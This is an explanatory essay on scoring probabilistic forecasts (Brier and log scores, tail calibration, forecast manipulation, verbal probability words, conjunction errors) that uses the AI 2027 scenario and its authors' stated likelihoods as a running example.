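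Some choices about grading can reasonably be made after publication. Researchers correct faulty tests and replace easy ones, and a forecaster can't make predictions about a test that nobody has written yet. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave this reason for having registered no predictions in AI 2027 on several tests they now consider important. But a grader who has already seen the results can pick the variables that favour one side. Lifland and Kokotajlo adopted the method that gave them the lower grade, so they were probably not flattering themselves in that instance.

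Graders can limit their own freedom by stating in advance what evidence would reverse their verdicts. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a different forecast of AGI by 2027, does this for each verdict. This makes later regrading more trustworthy, but not the first verdicts, because the grader chose what to assess two years after the forecast.

When nobody has fixed the variables beforehand, readers can check whether a verdict holds under other reasonable choices. All of Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figures are below 100%, so their finding that progress in 2025 was slower than in the story doesn't depend on the weights, although the size of the gap does. The result for METR's measure of task length does depend on which forecast it is compared with. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the team's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times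 the pace of the incorrect curve they had published. The published curve is the fairer test of what the team told readers in 2025, and the model's trajectory of the reasoning behind it.

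## How probability forecasts are scored, and where scoring fails in the tail

Lifland and Kokotajlo needed only dates to grade AI 2027 by its pace. When forecasters also state probabilities, readers can use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number, and average the scores over many events.

The most widely used scoring rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 20% forecast scores 0.2², or 0.04, if the event doesn't happen and 0.8², or 0.64, if it does. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. With natural logarithms, the 20% forecast scores 0.22 if the event doesn't happen and 1.61 if it does. Lower scores are better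 under both rules. The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them, so summing the differences over independent events gives the total evidence for one forecaster against the other.

Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what she believes. Suppose the true chance of an event is *q* and she reports *p*. Her expected Brier score is

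*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If the true chance is 5%, reporting 5% gives an expected score of 0.0475, while reporting 20% gives 0.07. The expected logarithmic score, −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), is also lowest when *p* equals *q*. In the same example, it is 0.199 for a report of 5% and 0.292 for a report of 20%.

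Some reasonable-looking scoring rules are not proper. One example penalizes forecasters by the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, rather than its square. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying 20% but only 0.20 for saying 0%. Under this rule, anyone who believes the chance is below 50% minimizes their expected penalty by saying 0%.

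The choice between the two proper rules matters most for rare events. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.9998, which are almost the same. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2, and a forecaster who gave it 0% would get an infinitely bad score.

A scenario's title year is harder to score than a probability. A common rule for dates counts the years between the named date and the real one, and under that rule a forecaster does best on average by naming her median. The rule is therefore unsuitable for a forecaster who names 2027 as her most likely year when her median is late in 2029. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) lists the mode, or most likely value, among the quantities for which no scoring rule makes the honest answer the uniquely best one. That result applies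 to quantities that vary continuously, such as an exact date. If graders divide time into calendar years and give a point for the right year, forecasters do best by naming their most likely year, but one who gave that year 18% gets the same point as one who gave it 90%.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can get a poor Brier score either because her probabilities are badly calibrated or because they don't separate the events that happen from those that don't, which is called poor discrimination.

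Foster and Hart (2023) illustrate the difference between calibration and discrimination with a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, and a second says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half of the days given 50%, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Foster and Hart measure calibration by squaring the gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on all the days that received the same forecast, then averaging the results. Both forecasters score 0. Foster and Hart call the rest of the Brier score refinement. It measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast, so it falls as discrimination improves. It is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second.

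The same thing happens with less extreme forecasts. Suppose 20 of 100 claims about AI come true. A forecaster who gave every claim 20% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16. Another gave 30% to 50 of the claims, of which 15 came true, and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 came true. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her score is lower, at 0.15, because she had some idea which claims were more likely to come true.

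### How many forecasts a test needs

Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to each of a series of independent events, and a critic thinks their true chance is 10%. The critic wants a test with at most a 5% chance of rejecting the 20% figure if it is correct, and an 80% chance of rejecting it if 10% is correct. With the usual approximation of the count of events by a bell curve, the number of forecasts needed is

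((1.645 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + 0.842 × √(0.1 × 0.9)) / (0.2 − 0.1))² ≈ 83.

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements. Out of 83 events, the forecaster expects about 17 to happen and the critic expects about 8. The critic can reject the forecaster's figure if 10 or fewer happen.

| Stated chance | True chance | Independent forecasts needed |
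|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 32 |
| 20% | 10% | 83 |
| 10% | 5% | 184 |
| 2% | 1% | 987 |

A forecaster who states twice the true probability of an event is much harder to catch when the event is rare. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on scoring probabilistic predictions, describes a more general limitation of scoring, which is that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

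The AI 2027 team has published two scenarios, AI 2027 and a 2026 sequel. At one independent scenario a year, a critic would need 83 years to find out whether scenarios the team rated 20% likely were really 10% likely. A single scenario contains dozens of claims, but the team chose most of them by intuition and attached no probabilities that a critic could test.

Even if they had, the claims would share causes. When every pair among *n* claims has a correlation of *r*, their average is only as informative as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent claims. With a modest correlation of 0.1, 83 claims are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and no number of claims could be equivalent to more than ten. Lengthening a scenario is therefore much less informative than making more forecasts about unrelated things.

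### Grading only the extreme cases

People seldom grade every forecast, and they usually ask who predicted what after something dramatic has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains why this habit gives credit to the wrong forecasters. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, the press paid great attention to economists who had predicted it and credited them with superior foresight. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

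Suppose 100 unrelated events each have a true chance of 1%, and one of them happens. Forecaster A gave each event 20% and forecaster B gave each 1%. Over the whole set, A's average Brier score is 0.046 and B's is 0.0099, so B did far better. On the one event that happened, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.98. Anyone who looked only at that event would conclude that A was the better forecaster, and A would have scored even better on it by giving every event 100%.

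Lerch and colleagues ran a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a signal and random noise, and the noise accounted for two-thirds of the variance. The "perfect" forecaster knew the signal. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the overall distribution of outcomes. The "extremist" knew the signal but added 2.5 to every forecast, a large exaggeration given that about two-thirds of outcomes fell between −1 and 1.

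| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist had by far the largest errors overall but the smallest among the extreme outcomes. The same reversal appeared when the researchers gave each forecaster a full probability distribution and used proper scores, because a proper score stops being proper if graders apply it only to outcomes above a threshold. The reversal depended on the outcomes being hard to predict. When the signal was strong compared with the noise, the perfect forecaster did best among the extreme outcomes too.

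They found a similar reversal in real data on American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters could change over time scored best over all quarters, but a simpler model with fixed parameters beat it in the roughly 10% of quarters with very low growth or very high inflation. Scoring only those quarters also made all four models in the study look better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

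*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that if nobody checks a forecast until disaster strikes, a forecaster can exaggerate the chance of disaster without penalty. For example, if superintelligence arrived in 2027, journalists would look for people who had named that year, and some of the people they found would have predicted it for every year since 2020. Checking only the AI deadlines that passed without incident is just as misleading, because the best score then goes to whoever gave everything a 0% chance.

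According to Lerch and colleagues, the only remedy is arguably to grade all the available cases. Graders may still group cases by forecast, such as all the events given a 20% chance, because that grouping doesn't depend on what happened. They may also use a weighted score that covers every case but gives more weight to the part of the distribution they care about. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster ranked first again under weighted scores.

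A score that gives extra weight to outcomes that have not yet happened favours the forecaster who gave them the least probability, whether or not that forecaster was right. A ranking weighted towards superintelligence would therefore put a sceptic first until superintelligence arrived.

### Testing the far tail

For still rarer outcomes, proper scores have a limit that careful selection of cases can't remove. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that no proper score can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. Mixing a small share of a much heavier-tailed distribution into the true one produces a forecast with the heavier tail, however small the share. As the share shrinks, the forecast's expected score approaches that of the true distribution. If the share is one part in a thousand, the forecast's probability for any yes-or-no event changes by at most 0.001, so its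 expected Brier score worsens by at most one millionth.

A 20% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027 is far from the extreme tail, and ordinary scores can test probabilities of that size if there are enough forecasts. The theorem matters more for questions such as how much damage the worst AI accident of a decade will do, where most of the expected harm may come from outcomes with a probability of one in a thousand or less.

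In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) propose checking the tail directly by testing both occurrence (how often outcomes exceed a high threshold) and severity (how far they exceed it). For occurrence, they divide the number of times outcomes exceeded the threshold by the sum of the probabilities the forecaster gave to exceeding it. The result should be close to 1. For severity, they compare the actual excesses with the predicted ones. If the forecasts are right, the actual excesses should be spread evenly over the percentiles of the predicted distribution, with a tenth of them in the top 10%.

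They applied this to 81,548 pairs of a one-day-ahead forecast and a measurement of rain and snow, from 112 weather stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. The thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 millimetres in a day. The highest was near the 99.5th percentile of earlier measurements, so one would expect roughly 400 measurements above it.

The study compared several ways of correcting the raw output of a European weather model. One used a logistic distribution, which has a fairly thin tail, and another used a distribution designed for extreme values. Both were well calibrated overall, and the logistic version had a better average score by about 1%, so someone who looked only at these standard checks would have chosen it. But it badly underestimated heavy rain. The extreme-value version did much better in the tail, although it still failed a formal test of severity at 5 and 10 millimetres.

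AI forecasters have almost none of what made this study possible. Rainfall is a single quantity that every station measures the same way, and the researchers had twenty years of past forecasts to fit their corrections and hundreds of extreme days to check. Nobody has observed superintelligence arrive, and people disagree about what would count as its arrival.

The distinction between occurrence and severity is still useful for reading a scenario. In AI 2027, superintelligence follows the superhuman coder by nine months. A forecaster could be right about when the coder arrives and badly wrong about how soon superintelligence follows, or the reverse. A single probability for superintelligence by the end of 2027 combines the two judgements, so a reader who sees only that number can't tell which to question.

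### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

The calculations so far assume that forecasters try to be accurate. But a forecaster who knows the test and cares only about passing it can do surprisingly well without knowing anything about the subject.

Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the outcomes. Suppose the opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule will be poorly calibrated, because every low forecast will precede rain and every high one a dry day. But if she randomises, for instance by tossing a coin to choose between 49% and 51%, the opponent must choose the weather before knowing her forecast. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who keeps track of her past errors and randomises in the right way can become almost perfectly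 calibrated in the long run, whatever outcomes the opponent picks.

To use this method, a forecaster must know the test in advance, see each outcome before making the next forecast, and continue for a long time. AI 2027 was a fixed document published once, so its writers couldn't have used this method. It is a bigger concern when someone builds a reputation from thousands of short-term forecasts and offers that reputation as a reason to trust a long-term one.

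Alvaro Sandroni and others extended the result from calibration to much wider classes of tests. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) summarises this literature and reports that someone who knows the test but nothing about the subject can also pass many of the tests that a forecaster with the correct model would pass.

Popper's requirement that theories rule something out doesn't screen out forecasters who know nothing. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Falsifiability*, imagine that Alice wants to know what colours of ball are in an urn and hires Bob, who may not have looked inside. She accepts only a falsifiable report, so Bob must say that at least one colour can't be drawn, and she fines him if it is. If there are ten possible colours and Bob knows nothing, he can pick one at random and declare it impossible. Whatever the urn contains, he has only a 10% chance of paying the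 fine.

They then prove a much stronger version, in which Alice collects data forever and Bob must submit a complete theory at the start. Whatever data have come in so far, his theory must rule out some way they could continue. Bob can still choose such a theory at random so that the chance of refutation is as small as he wants, whatever data Alice collects. A reader who praises a scenario for making falsifiable predictions should therefore ask how likely those predictions were to fail if the writer knew nothing, because a prediction that would survive nine times out of ten by luck is weak evidence of insight.

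Olszewski and Sandroni also describe a contract that only an informed forecaster would accept, under which he pays a penalty if his theory fails a specially designed test. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), they construct a test that is unlikely to reject a correct theory and that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass by randomising. However, the test could take far longer to expose an ignorant forecaster than anyone is willing to wait.

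Comparing rival forecasters also makes cheating harder. Allen and colleagues mention a standard called cross-calibration, which requires a forecaster to be calibrated even after graders account for the other forecasts. Suppose graders collect all the events to which forecaster A gave 20% and forecaster B gave 1%. The frequency of those events can't match both numbers, so with enough events at least one forecaster will fail. Forecasters who know the true probabilities will pass whatever their rivals say, but those who don't can no longer pass just by being right on average.

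The Brier score offers some protection because it rewards discrimination as well as calibration, which is also why it favoured the first of the two rain forecasters. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* recommends judging expertise by the full Brier score, since anyone can make their calibration error as small as they like. Discrimination is harder to fake because it requires knowing which events are more likely than others.

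### Taleb's objection and Tetlock's reply

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader known for his work on rare events, thinks that scoring yes-or-no forecasts misses what matters about extreme risks. Taleb (2020) wrote that the Brier score is well suited to forecasts of whether a quantity will pass a threshold, but not to forecasts of the quantity itself.

Suppose two forecasters both give a 5% chance that an AI accident will cause more than $1 billion of damage next year. One thinks such an accident would cost $2 billion on average, and the other thinks it would cost $200 billion. They will get identical Brier scores whatever happens, although the first expects an average loss of $100 million from such accidents next year and the second expects $10 billion. An insurer couldn't use these scores to choose between the two forecasts, even though relying on the wrong one could bankrupt it.

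Taleb adds that the average may be impossible to learn from data when a distribution is fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous outcomes account for most of the total. He calculates that it would take about 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average of the distribution behind the "80/20" rule as reliably as 30 observations would for a bell curve. He concludes that people facing such risks should study the tail's properties and take precautions early. He also dismissed the work on "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, as a masquerade.

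After Taleb and his co-authors repeated the charge in 2022, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led that work, replied with his colleagues Lu and Mellers in *False Dichotomy Alert*. They say they never set out to measure the tails of distributions. An American intelligence research agency wanted better forecasts on questions that would soon have a clear answer, such as whether a government would fall within the year. The organisers chose questions about events that experts had given a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the superforecasting team's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of competing groups.

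Tetlock and colleagues argue that better forecasting improves the tradeoff between missed threats and false alarms, while Taleb's approach concerns how many false alarms to accept when the threat is catastrophic. They illustrate the difference with hypothetical curves based on tournament results. To catch half of all real threats, superforecasters would have to raise a false alarm in 16% of harmless cases, and ordinary forecasters in 31%. Someone who follows Taleb's advice and accepts many more false alarms would still get fewer of them by using the better forecasters to catch the same share of threats.

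They also doubt that anyone can take precautions without judging probabilities. People have told catastrophic stories about genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, and a government that rejected every technology with a frightening enough story would reject a great many. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some risk claims are frivolous, and separating those from the serious ones takes at least a rough judgement of how likely each harm is.

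This part of the reply is convincing, but it does not answer Taleb's point about the size of losses. Nearly everyone dies in the race ending of AI 2027, yet a Brier score for the date of superintelligence would be the same if the story ended with a mild recession. A reader deciding how much to prepare has to consider both the chance and the harm. The harm can justify preparing for a 20% case or even a 2% case, but it is not evidence about which number is right.

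Tetlock and colleagues accept that forecasts of threats as large as a war between America and China should give full distributions of outcomes, and that they should be scored by rules, such as the logarithmic one, that heavily penalise dismissing an event that then happens. They expect their training methods to help less and less as events become rarer, and nobody has established where the benefit runs out. The tournaments covered a range of probabilities that includes the hypothetical forecaster's 20% for superintelligence by 2027 but not her rival's 1%. A good tournament record would therefore be somewhat better evidence for her judgement than for his, although the tournament questions were about much nearer and more familiar events.

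## Experiments on how people read, write and defend forecasts

A scoring rule needs a probability, but scenario writers often publish only a word such as "plausible" and leave readers to guess the number. Researchers have studied how widely those guesses vary, how a detailed story changes the probabilities people assign, and what forecasters say after they turn out to be wrong. The experiments below are about politics, climate, avalanches and tennis rather than AI. Readers and writers of AI scenarios may have the same habits, but these experiments can't show how strong those habits are among them.

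### What readers take a word to mean

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that drafted the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had been thinking of 65-35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20-80 to 80-20.

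Kent questioned his colleagues only after the estimate came out and wrote about it almost fourteen years later, so his account is weak evidence about how people in general read the phrase. But it does show that co-authors can approve a sentence without agreeing on its probability. AI 2027 had five writers, who could also have agreed on the words "best guess" while disagreeing on the probability.

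Kent responded with a chart that tied five phrases to ranges of probability. "Probable", for instance, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. He gave "possible" no range and reserved it for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds analysts could not estimate. He wrote that it is possible for any of ten horses to win a race, even the one with three legs. He treated "conceivable", "could", "may" and "might" as synonyms for "possible". By his standard, neither "superintelligence could arrive in 2027" nor "we can't rule it out" states a probability.

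Kent knew that people often use "possible" for a low probability, below 40%, 30% or 20%. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found that respondents generally agreed about "probable" and its equivalents but disagreed a lot about other terms. Kent also noticed that calling an important event "unlikely" when it has a 30% chance sounds more dismissive than the writer intends. A forecaster who gives superintelligence a 20% chance therefore has an honest reason to prefer "plausible" to "unlikely", even though "plausible" is vaguer.

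This kind of ambiguity can mislead decision-makers. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy in a written report that it had "a fair chance". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

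*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment with 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia. Each participant read eight sentences from American intelligence reports, including one that said Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate, and gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability the writers had meant. Official guidelines assign each phrase a range, such as 5–20% for "very unlikely" and 55–80% for "likely". One group saw only the sentences, while three other groups could also find the official ranges, each in a different place.

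The researchers measured how much each participant's range overlapped with the official one. If someone answered 1–15% for "very unlikely", the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered together, so the overlap was 53%.

| Where readers could find the official range | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
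| In a box that appeared under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets beside the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Printing the numbers beside the words helped far more than linking to a table of them. Only 47% of the people given the link ever opened the table, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight sentences. Many readers will therefore probably miss a median that a scenario writer gives in a footnote or a later interview.

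David Budescu and colleagues had earlier tested brackets in sentences from reports by the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science. Average overlap was 18.5% with a link and 33.6% with brackets, so readers still often disagreed with the printed range. Their interpretations of the phrases also depended on their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Wintle and colleagues found no relationship between political orientation and best estimates, but they hadn't asked for opinions on the subjects of the reports. If readers of AI forecasts behave like Budescu's participants, someone who already fears superintelligence will read "plausible" as a higher probability than a sceptic will.

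Experts disagree about these words too. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a 2025 study in Scotland, found that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One thought it meant that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. The researchers suggest that some forecasters consider even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche high. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone may also use "likely" for low probabilities. Official definitions differ as well. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" starts at 66% on the IPCC's scale and at 60% on NATO's.

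Wintle and colleagues did not test "plausible", "could" or "can't rule out", and a sentence about Afghanistan is very different from a long story about AI. But "likely" has an official range that readers can learn, while Kent deliberately gave "could" none. A writer could avoid most of the confusion by writing "plausible (about a 20% chance by the end of 2027)". A Canadian intelligence unit adopted a similar style between 2004 and 2011, printing "1/10" after "very unlikely". Its staff resisted at first, partly because they worried that numbers would look like scientific measurements, but they got used to it.

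### How detail changes belief

A story can also change what readers believe about the event itself. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested this in experiments published in 1983. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year.

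The combination includes the suspension, so it cannot be more probable than the suspension alone. Yet the forecasters gave the combination an average probability of 0.47% and the suspension alone 0.14% (both are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers). Their average estimate for a 30% fall in American oil consumption was 0.22%, but it rose to 0.36% for the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Among 245 Canadian students, the average estimate was 2.2% for a flood that killed more than 1,000 people in North America and 3.1% for an equally deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake.

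Each forecaster saw only one version, so none gave two contradictory answers. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on these experiments, points out that this design prevented forecasters from misreading "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". But the mention of Poland may have alerted one group to a route to a crisis that the other had overlooked, in which case the lower estimate was the worse one. Nobody knows the true probability, so the experiment can't show whether the detailed version made people overestimate the danger or the short version made them underestimate it.

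Suppose a reader raises her probability of superintelligence by the end of 2027 from 5% to 15% after reading AI 2027. Part of the increase may be reasonable if she had never considered that AI systems might speed up the research that produces their successors. The increase is harder to justify if it happened because the stolen model and the 6–4 committee vote made the story feel real, since those details make the story as a whole less probable. She could test her new estimate by asking which parts of the story changed her mind and whether they make superintelligence by that date more likely.

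Other experiments found the error in people who saw both versions. In 1980, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to suppose that the tennis champion Björn Borg would reach the 1981 Wimbledon final. Of these, 72% ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" as more likely than "Borg will lose the first set". A separate group of 56 students matched possible results to these descriptions and made very few mistakes, so confusing wording probably did not cause the error.

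A detail is especially persuasive when it seems to explain the event. In one experiment, 58% of 115 students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% of another group made the corresponding mistake when the age belonged to a second, unrelated man. Scenario writers try to connect events by cause and effect, which helps readers understand how AI might develop but also makes this mistake more likely.

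Betting didn't remove the error. In one problem, students bet on a sequence of coloured die rolls, with a $25 prize if it appeared. One of the sequences was the same as another but with an extra roll at the beginning, so it could never be the better bet. It was chosen by 65% of those playing for real money and 62% of those playing hypothetically. AI Futures Project's offer to bet with critics can put disagreements on record, but a willingness to bet doesn't guarantee that either side has consistent probabilities.

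Counting cases reduced the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages in a version of the health survey problem, 65% of students wrongly gave a higher figure to the more detailed description. The error rate fell to 25% when students instead estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11% when they also estimated how many were over 55. A reader of AI 2027 could imagine 100 futures and estimate how many contain superintelligence by the end of 2027, then how many of those also contain China stealing a model. The numbers would still be guesses, but the reader would be less likely to make the second larger than the first.

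Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so the error rates don't show how often people misjudge ordinary forecasts. They also saw good uses for scenarios, such as stimulating the imagination and establishing that an outcome is feasible. They wrote that a forecast of 6–9% inflation may be more valuable than one of 3–12%, although the wider range is more likely to prove correct. By the same reasoning, a scenario writer can reasonably offer a more specific but less probable forecast, provided readers know how much less probable it is.

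### Imagining several futures

Writing several scenarios may not keep people from overestimating how likely each one is. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock described exercises in which experts imagined possible futures in more detail, including ones in which Canada stayed together or Quebec left. As the experts added detail, each future came to seem more likely to them, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes summed to more than one.

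The exercises most affected flexible thinkers, whom Tetlock calls foxes. They usually forecast better than hedgehogs, his name for experts who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes may have found it easier to take each new story seriously, which is normally a strength. The total of their probabilities shows that at least one was too high, but not which one.

Suppose someone reads four AI scenarios, at most one of which can happen, and gives each a 40% chance. Her total is 160%. She could scale each figure down to 25%, but the total would still be too high if there is some chance that none of the four happens. A reader could make a similar mistake with AI 2027, whose race and slowdown endings share everything up to October 2027. If she gives that shared part a 10% chance, the two endings together can have at most 10%, however convincing she finds each one.

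### What rounding costs

Some analysts defend vague words by arguing that nobody can reliably tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance in world politics, so numbers would only give an illusion of rigour. Kent had some sympathy with this view. He cut his first chart from eleven grades of probability to five because the distinctions were too sharp for the evidence.

Friedman and colleagues, including Tetlock, tested the objection with data from the tournaments in which Tetlock had identified superforecasters. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015, rounded each one to the midpoint of a verbal category, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. For instance, a phrase such as "we believe" means only that something is more likely than not. Sorting forecasts that coarsely leaves two categories, so every forecast is rounded to either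 25% or 75%.

| Categories used for rounding | Average worsening, all forecasters | Average worsening, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven phrases in the 2015 American guidelines | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| More or less likely than not | 31.4% | 562% |

The figures for superforecasters are large partly because their original scores were close to zero. If a superforecaster gave a 2% chance to an event that didn't happen, rounding to 25% would raise her Brier score from 0.0004 to 0.0625. A few questions also raised the averages, but the median loss from using two categories was still 142% for superforecasters and 22% for everyone.

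For most forecasters, seven well-defined phrases did almost as well as exact numbers. The case against labels that divide the scale into only two or three parts is stronger. Suppose forecaster A gives superintelligence by the end of 2027 a 20% chance and forecaster B gives it 1%. Both would have "low confidence" that it will arrive. If each forecast were rounded to the midpoint of one of three equal ranges, both would be about 17%, and no outcome could favour one forecaster over the other. With seven equal ranges, A would be at about 21% and B at about 7%. If superintelligence then arrived by the end of 2027, the result would favour A by 3 to 1, compared with 20 to 1 under their original numbers.

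The study has two limits that matter for AI scenarios. First, the forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so the results can't show whether anyone can distinguish a 20% chance from a 25% chance several years ahead. Second, every forecaster gave numbers, which the researchers later rounded. A direct comparison would have randomly assigned some people to forecast in words. But the difference between A and B is so large that even a rough "one in five" or "one in a hundred" would give readers most of what they need.

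### Excuses after a miss

Forecasters often respond to a failed forecast by explaining what they really meant. Tetlock studied such explanations in the main project of *Expert Political Judgment*, which ran for almost twenty years. Participants rated three outcomes of a political or economic event from 0 to 10, according to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*. For example, they rated whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Some 280 experts made about 28,000 predictions, and Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing. When Tetlock re-interviewed experts about events such as the fate of the Soviet Union, those who had been 80% confident had been right only about half the time.

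Many of the experts defended their original views by saying that they had been off on timing, that the event had almost happened or that they had been unlucky, according to a CXO Advisory summary of Tetlock's book. Others said they had made "the right mistake", because it was better to be safe than sorry. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that the experts often asked for leniency because their own prediction was a near miss, but almost nobody offered it to others whose predictions had failed. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for these defences, and the hedgehogs still did worse.

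That double standard is good evidence that people use these excuses selectively. A particular excuse may still be true, since some predictions do miss by only a few months.

Suppose 2027 ends without superintelligence and two forecasters both say, "It was always a fast case." In 2025, one had recorded a 20% chance of superintelligence by then, so she is repeating her forecast, while the other had recorded 80% and is changing his. The miss is evidence against her forecast by a factor of at most 1.25, and against his by a factor of up to 5. If he had published only a vivid story about 2027, nobody could know which probability he had held, and he might misremember it himself. Collins reports that by the end of Tetlock's study, forecasters who had started out thinking they were good at forecasting sounded like radical sceptics about it.

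Giving probabilities for a full set of dates also limits how long a forecaster can claim to be "just off on timing". The forecaster with the invented curve gave superintelligence a 52% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, so a two-year delay would fit her forecast. She gave it 77% by the end of 2032 and 90% by the end of 2040. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2032, that will count against her forecast by up to 4.3 to 1, rising to as much as 10 to 1 if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2040. A writer who recorded no later dates can postpone the event every year without contradicting the original forecast.

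A forecaster can claim to have been "almost right" only if she chose beforehand how to measure closeness. For example, she might have said in 2025 that an AI system able to complete month-long research projects alone would mean the superhuman coder was close. She should also apply the same allowance to her opponents. If she wants partial credit for predicting December 2027 when the coder arrives in February 2028, then a sceptic who said "not before 2028" should get partial credit if it arrives in November 2027.

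The "right mistake" defence is that overestimating a danger does less harm than underestimating it. Someone who wrote "20%, but prepare anyway, because the harm would be enormous" can repeat that advice unchanged if the event doesn't happen. The defence isn't honestly open to a forecaster who wrote 60% to frighten people into preparing, because using it would mean admitting that the number was never a real estimate.

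A recorded probability can show that a defence is consistent with the original forecast, but not that the forecast was good. Friedman's *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) gives the example of generals who predict a 70% chance of winning a battle and then lose it. They may have judged badly or been unlucky.

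## What the authors of AI 2027 said about its likelihood

If 2027 ends without superintelligence and the AI 2027 team says the scenario was always a fast case, readers can check that claim against what the team published in April 2025. The team described the scenario in several ways at launch, not all of which mean the same thing.

### The labels at the launch

On the scenario's website, AI Futures Project began by predicting that superhuman AI would have an enormous impact over the next decade, and called the story its "best guess about what that might look like". Strictly, this is a guess about what the change would involve, and a decade allows for dates after 2027. The writers compared their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, which someone can attempt without expecting a war that year.

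AI 2027's supporting research includes the *Takeoff Forecast*, which explicitly assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and dates the later AI systems from there. If the coder arrives in 2029 instead, those dates will be untested rather than wrong, but readers could still compare the actual gaps between milestones with the predicted ones.

Kokotajlo's median had moved past 2027 before publication. The team disclosed this in the scenario's first footnote, attached to the "best guess" sentence. Readers who skipped the footnote saw 2027 in the title, a best guess in the foreword and "predictive accuracy" as the goal, so they could easily have concluded that the team expected superhuman AI in 2027.

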